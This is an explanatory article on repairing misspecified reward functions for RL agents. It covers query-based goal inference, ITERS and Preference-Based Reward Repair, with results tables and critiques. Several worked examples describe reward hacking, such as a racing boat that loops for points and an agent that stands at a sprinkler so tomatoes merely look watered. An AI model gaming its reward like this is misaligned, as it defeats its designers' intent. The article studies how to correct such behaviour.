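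Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 if s is the start, otherwise 0) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

where the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. This means that the robot can only be in a state if it started there or came from somewhere else. The return is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a). The procedure is as follows:

1. Find the highest possible return in the person's imagined world.
2. For each state, find the policy with this return that visits the state most. If even that policy never goes there, the state may be forbidden.
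3. For each state, look for a policy with this return that never goes there. If there is none, the state may be a goal.
4. In the real world, look for a policy that visits every possible goal and no possibly forbidden state. Give each of these states a variable d ≥ 0 for how far the policy breaks its rule, and minimise the sum of all the d's.
5. If every d is zero, use the policy. Otherwise, ask the person about the states where d is positive. Keep the rules that the person confirms, drop the others and return to step 4.

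In step 4, d equals the number of visits to a state that may be forbidden. For a state that may be a goal, the number of visits plus d must reach some minimum. Mechergui and Sreedharan print this minimum as 0, but every policy would meet that, so it has to be a small positive number.

Suppose the robot vacuum's owner rewards it for reaching the kitchen by the shortest route. The owner thinks the study door is shut and the hall is the only way there, but the door is open and the study is a short cut. In the owner's imagined world, every optimal policy passes through the hall and none enters the study. The robot therefore takes the hall without asking. If a box blocks the hall, it asks whether it must avoid the study and whether it must pass through the hall. It takes the short cut if both answers are no, and otherwise reports that it can't do the task as expected.

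Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world in which the simulated person was wrong about some detail, such as a moving walkway or the position of the obstacles. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

| Grid world | Cells | Questions asked | Expectations broken by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 121 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 121 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
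| Four rooms | 144 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 121 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 81 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The new algorithm broke no expectations and took less than four minutes even on these grids. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

The last column is weak evidence against inverse reward design, even though Mechergui and Sreedharan give it that label. They skipped the inference over rewards and gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state. Their version of the method also couldn't ask questions. Their own algorithm's perfect results depend on truthful answers and an exact model of the person's beliefs, which a designer would rarely have. They also leave out rewards that are wrong because of a bug in the code.

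### Goals too obvious to mention

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption about beliefs by letting the robot consider several models of what the person might believe. It studies goals that people leave unstated because they seem unavoidable. For example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum, expecting to cross the river and see the city centre on the way, but doesn't know about the metro, which goes underneath both.

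In the tourist's imagined city, the river crossing is a bottleneck, a state that every path to the goal passes through. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the method gives a small reward for reaching the goal and a much larger penalty for visiting the state. If the best possible return is above zero, some path avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models and works out which combinations of them it can visit on the way to the goal. It then plans its questions to ask as few as possible on average. It asks first about bottlenecks that it can't visit at all, because it would have to ask about those anyway.

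On grids of 4 by 4 cells, the method took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On grids of 8 by 8 cells, it took about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments and saved no questions in the fourth. But the calculations took more than five minutes, and each setting had only three trials. Tulli and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users.

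Language models could also benefit from asking questions. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), which builds on this line of work, starts from the observation that they seldom ask users to clarify their requests, even though requests are often ambiguous.

### Adding a correction to the old reward

Another approach is to keep the old reward and learn only what to add to it. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) describe an early version, ITERS, in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*. After each period of training, a user watches the agent's ten highest-scoring runs, marks any bad stretch and explains what is wrong with it, for example too many lane changes. The program makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch by randomising everything the explanation doesn't mention. A neural network learns to recognise such stretches, and the agent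 receives a penalty for them on top of the old reward.

In one test, an agent on a grid lost a point for every step forward but nothing for turning, so it turned on the spot forever. Users corrected this by marking an average of three stretches of its behaviour. A stock-keeping task needed about four, but a driving task in which the agent changed lanes too often needed 123. The work involved is greater than these numbers suggest, because a user might have to watch up to 500 runs, in 50 rounds of ten. All the users were simulated. The penalty also had to be the right strength. In the grid task, doubling the penalty from its best value slowed learning, probably because it discouraged good behaviour as well.

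Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks people only which of two runs is better. The new reward is

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_old(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. PBRR also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round goes as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
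2. Record runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare runs from one with runs from the other.
4. Fit g to all the comparisons so far, and go back to step 1.

A comparison doesn't determine the correction. If a person prefers run A but the old reward ranks B higher, g can either raise A or lower B. PBRR chooses between them by minimising the sum of three terms, where g(A) is the total correction over run A:

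- the usual preference loss, which is small when the new reward ranks the runs as the person did
- λ₁ times the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs that the old reward ranked correctly
- λ₂ times the average of g(A)² over pairs that it ranked wrongly, where A is the preferred run

The second term keeps the reward unchanged where it already works. The third penalizes raising the better run's reward, so g mostly lowers the worse run's. This suits rewards that are too high for some bad behaviour, as in most known cases of reward hacking. The weights on both terms shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually outweigh them.

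Suppose the racing boat has three courses to choose from, and the reference policy is the slow race:

| Course | Old reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 12 | 0 |
| Fast race | 10 | 10 |
| Slow race | 6 | 5 |

The boat loops, and the person prefers the slow race to the loop. PBRR lowers the loop's reward to below 6 and leaves the other rewards unchanged, so the boat switches to the fast race after a single comparison. With the preference loss alone, g might instead raise the slow race's reward above 10, and the boat would copy the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this happen in a grid world.

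They also give an example in which PBRR gets stuck. In the boat's case, suppose a fourth course has an old reward of 11 and a true reward of 7. Once the loop's reward has been corrected, the boat takes this course. The person prefers it to the slow race, and the reward already ranks the two that way, so PBRR makes no further corrections and the boat never switches to the fast race, which is better.

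### What PBRR guarantees and how many comparisons it needs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. One is for a variant that sometimes compares other pairs of policies, choosing those whose difference is most uncertain given the data so far. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features, this variant's total loss over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so its average loss per round falls by about half when the number of rounds quadruples.

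They tested the simpler version described above, which has a weaker guarantee. Once its policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every pair of runs without error and judge each run by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The reference policy can be poor, so a policy that meets this guarantee may also be poor.

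The benchmarks were the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators and a small grid world where the agent has to water tomatoes. In the grid world, standing at a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the old reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. The reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes. In each round, a simulated person compared every recorded run of the new policy with every recorded run of the reference policy.

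| Simulator | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, traffic | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Glucose | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Epidemic | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, PBRR had a substantially higher true return than every competing method in all the simulators except traffic, where learning a reward function from scratch did equally well. By the end, no method had beaten PBRR in any simulator. In the tomato world, the reward function learned from scratch was still wrong after 1,800 comparisons. It rewarded every entry into a tomato cell, so the agent stayed at one tomato instead of watering them all.

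The reference policy was important as a contrast to the agent's behavior. A competing method also learned a correction to the old reward but compared only the agent's own runs. Because the agent always headed for the sprinkler, the runs differed mainly in how many tomatoes it passed on the way. The learned correction therefore rewarded those few tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. A reference policy with random settings worked about as well as the normal one, so it seems more important for the reference policy to behave differently from the agent than to behave well.

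The comparisons came from the simulators' true rewards with some random error, because paying experts to make so many would have cost too much. A person could produce all 361 comparisons in a round by ranking 38 runs, which seems manageable, but ranking 158 epidemics of 192 steps each would be hard. In the tomato world, slightly noisier comparisons did no harm, but performance fell when the noise doubled, meaning that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. In the glucose simulator, a policy trained on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually got worse.

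### When repair saves work, and when the old reward misleads

Repair probably saves the most work when people can recognise a bad result but can't produce a good one. Nobody can demonstrate the ideal response to an epidemic, and few people could choose thousands of insulin doses in a row. PBRR can also account for something the designers forgot, such as the political consequences of lockdowns, because its correction isn't limited to the features they listed.

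Demonstrations may take less effort where people can easily do the task. Abbeel and Ng's driving program reproduced each style from a single two-minute drive, while ITERS needed 123 marked stretches for lane changes alone. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a yes-or-no answer gives less information than a whole drive. For the racing boat, recording a few races past the lagoon would probably have taken less effort than making hundreds of comparisons.

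The old reward also has to be informative. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started PBRR in the tomato world from a random reward, it didn't reach near-optimal performance, and they recommend learning from scratch when the starting reward is uninformative. A reward that is too harsh on good behaviour is less of a problem. PBRR needed more comparisons but still repaired one that penalised watering some of the tomatoes.

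An old reward is most misleading when it accurately describes a goal that people no longer have. After the dog arrives, inverse reward design would still infer from the vacuum's reward that the owners want a clean living room. The algorithm by Mechergui and Sreedharan would treat the living room as a possible goal and would never query the owners if the robot could clean it. PBRR could learn from complaints, but the kitchen needs a higher reward, and the third term in PBRR's objective discourages raising any reward until that term's weight has shrunk. A few demonstrations in the kitchen would be a better start.

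Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard inverse reward design and IRL as complementary, and their maximum-entropy approximation suggests a simple way to combine them. Designers can count the old reward as β pretend demonstrations and add real ones to the same calculation. With β = 5 and ten real runs, the old reward would supply a third of the demonstrations. If the goal has changed since the reward was written, designers can ignore the old reward by setting β to zero.
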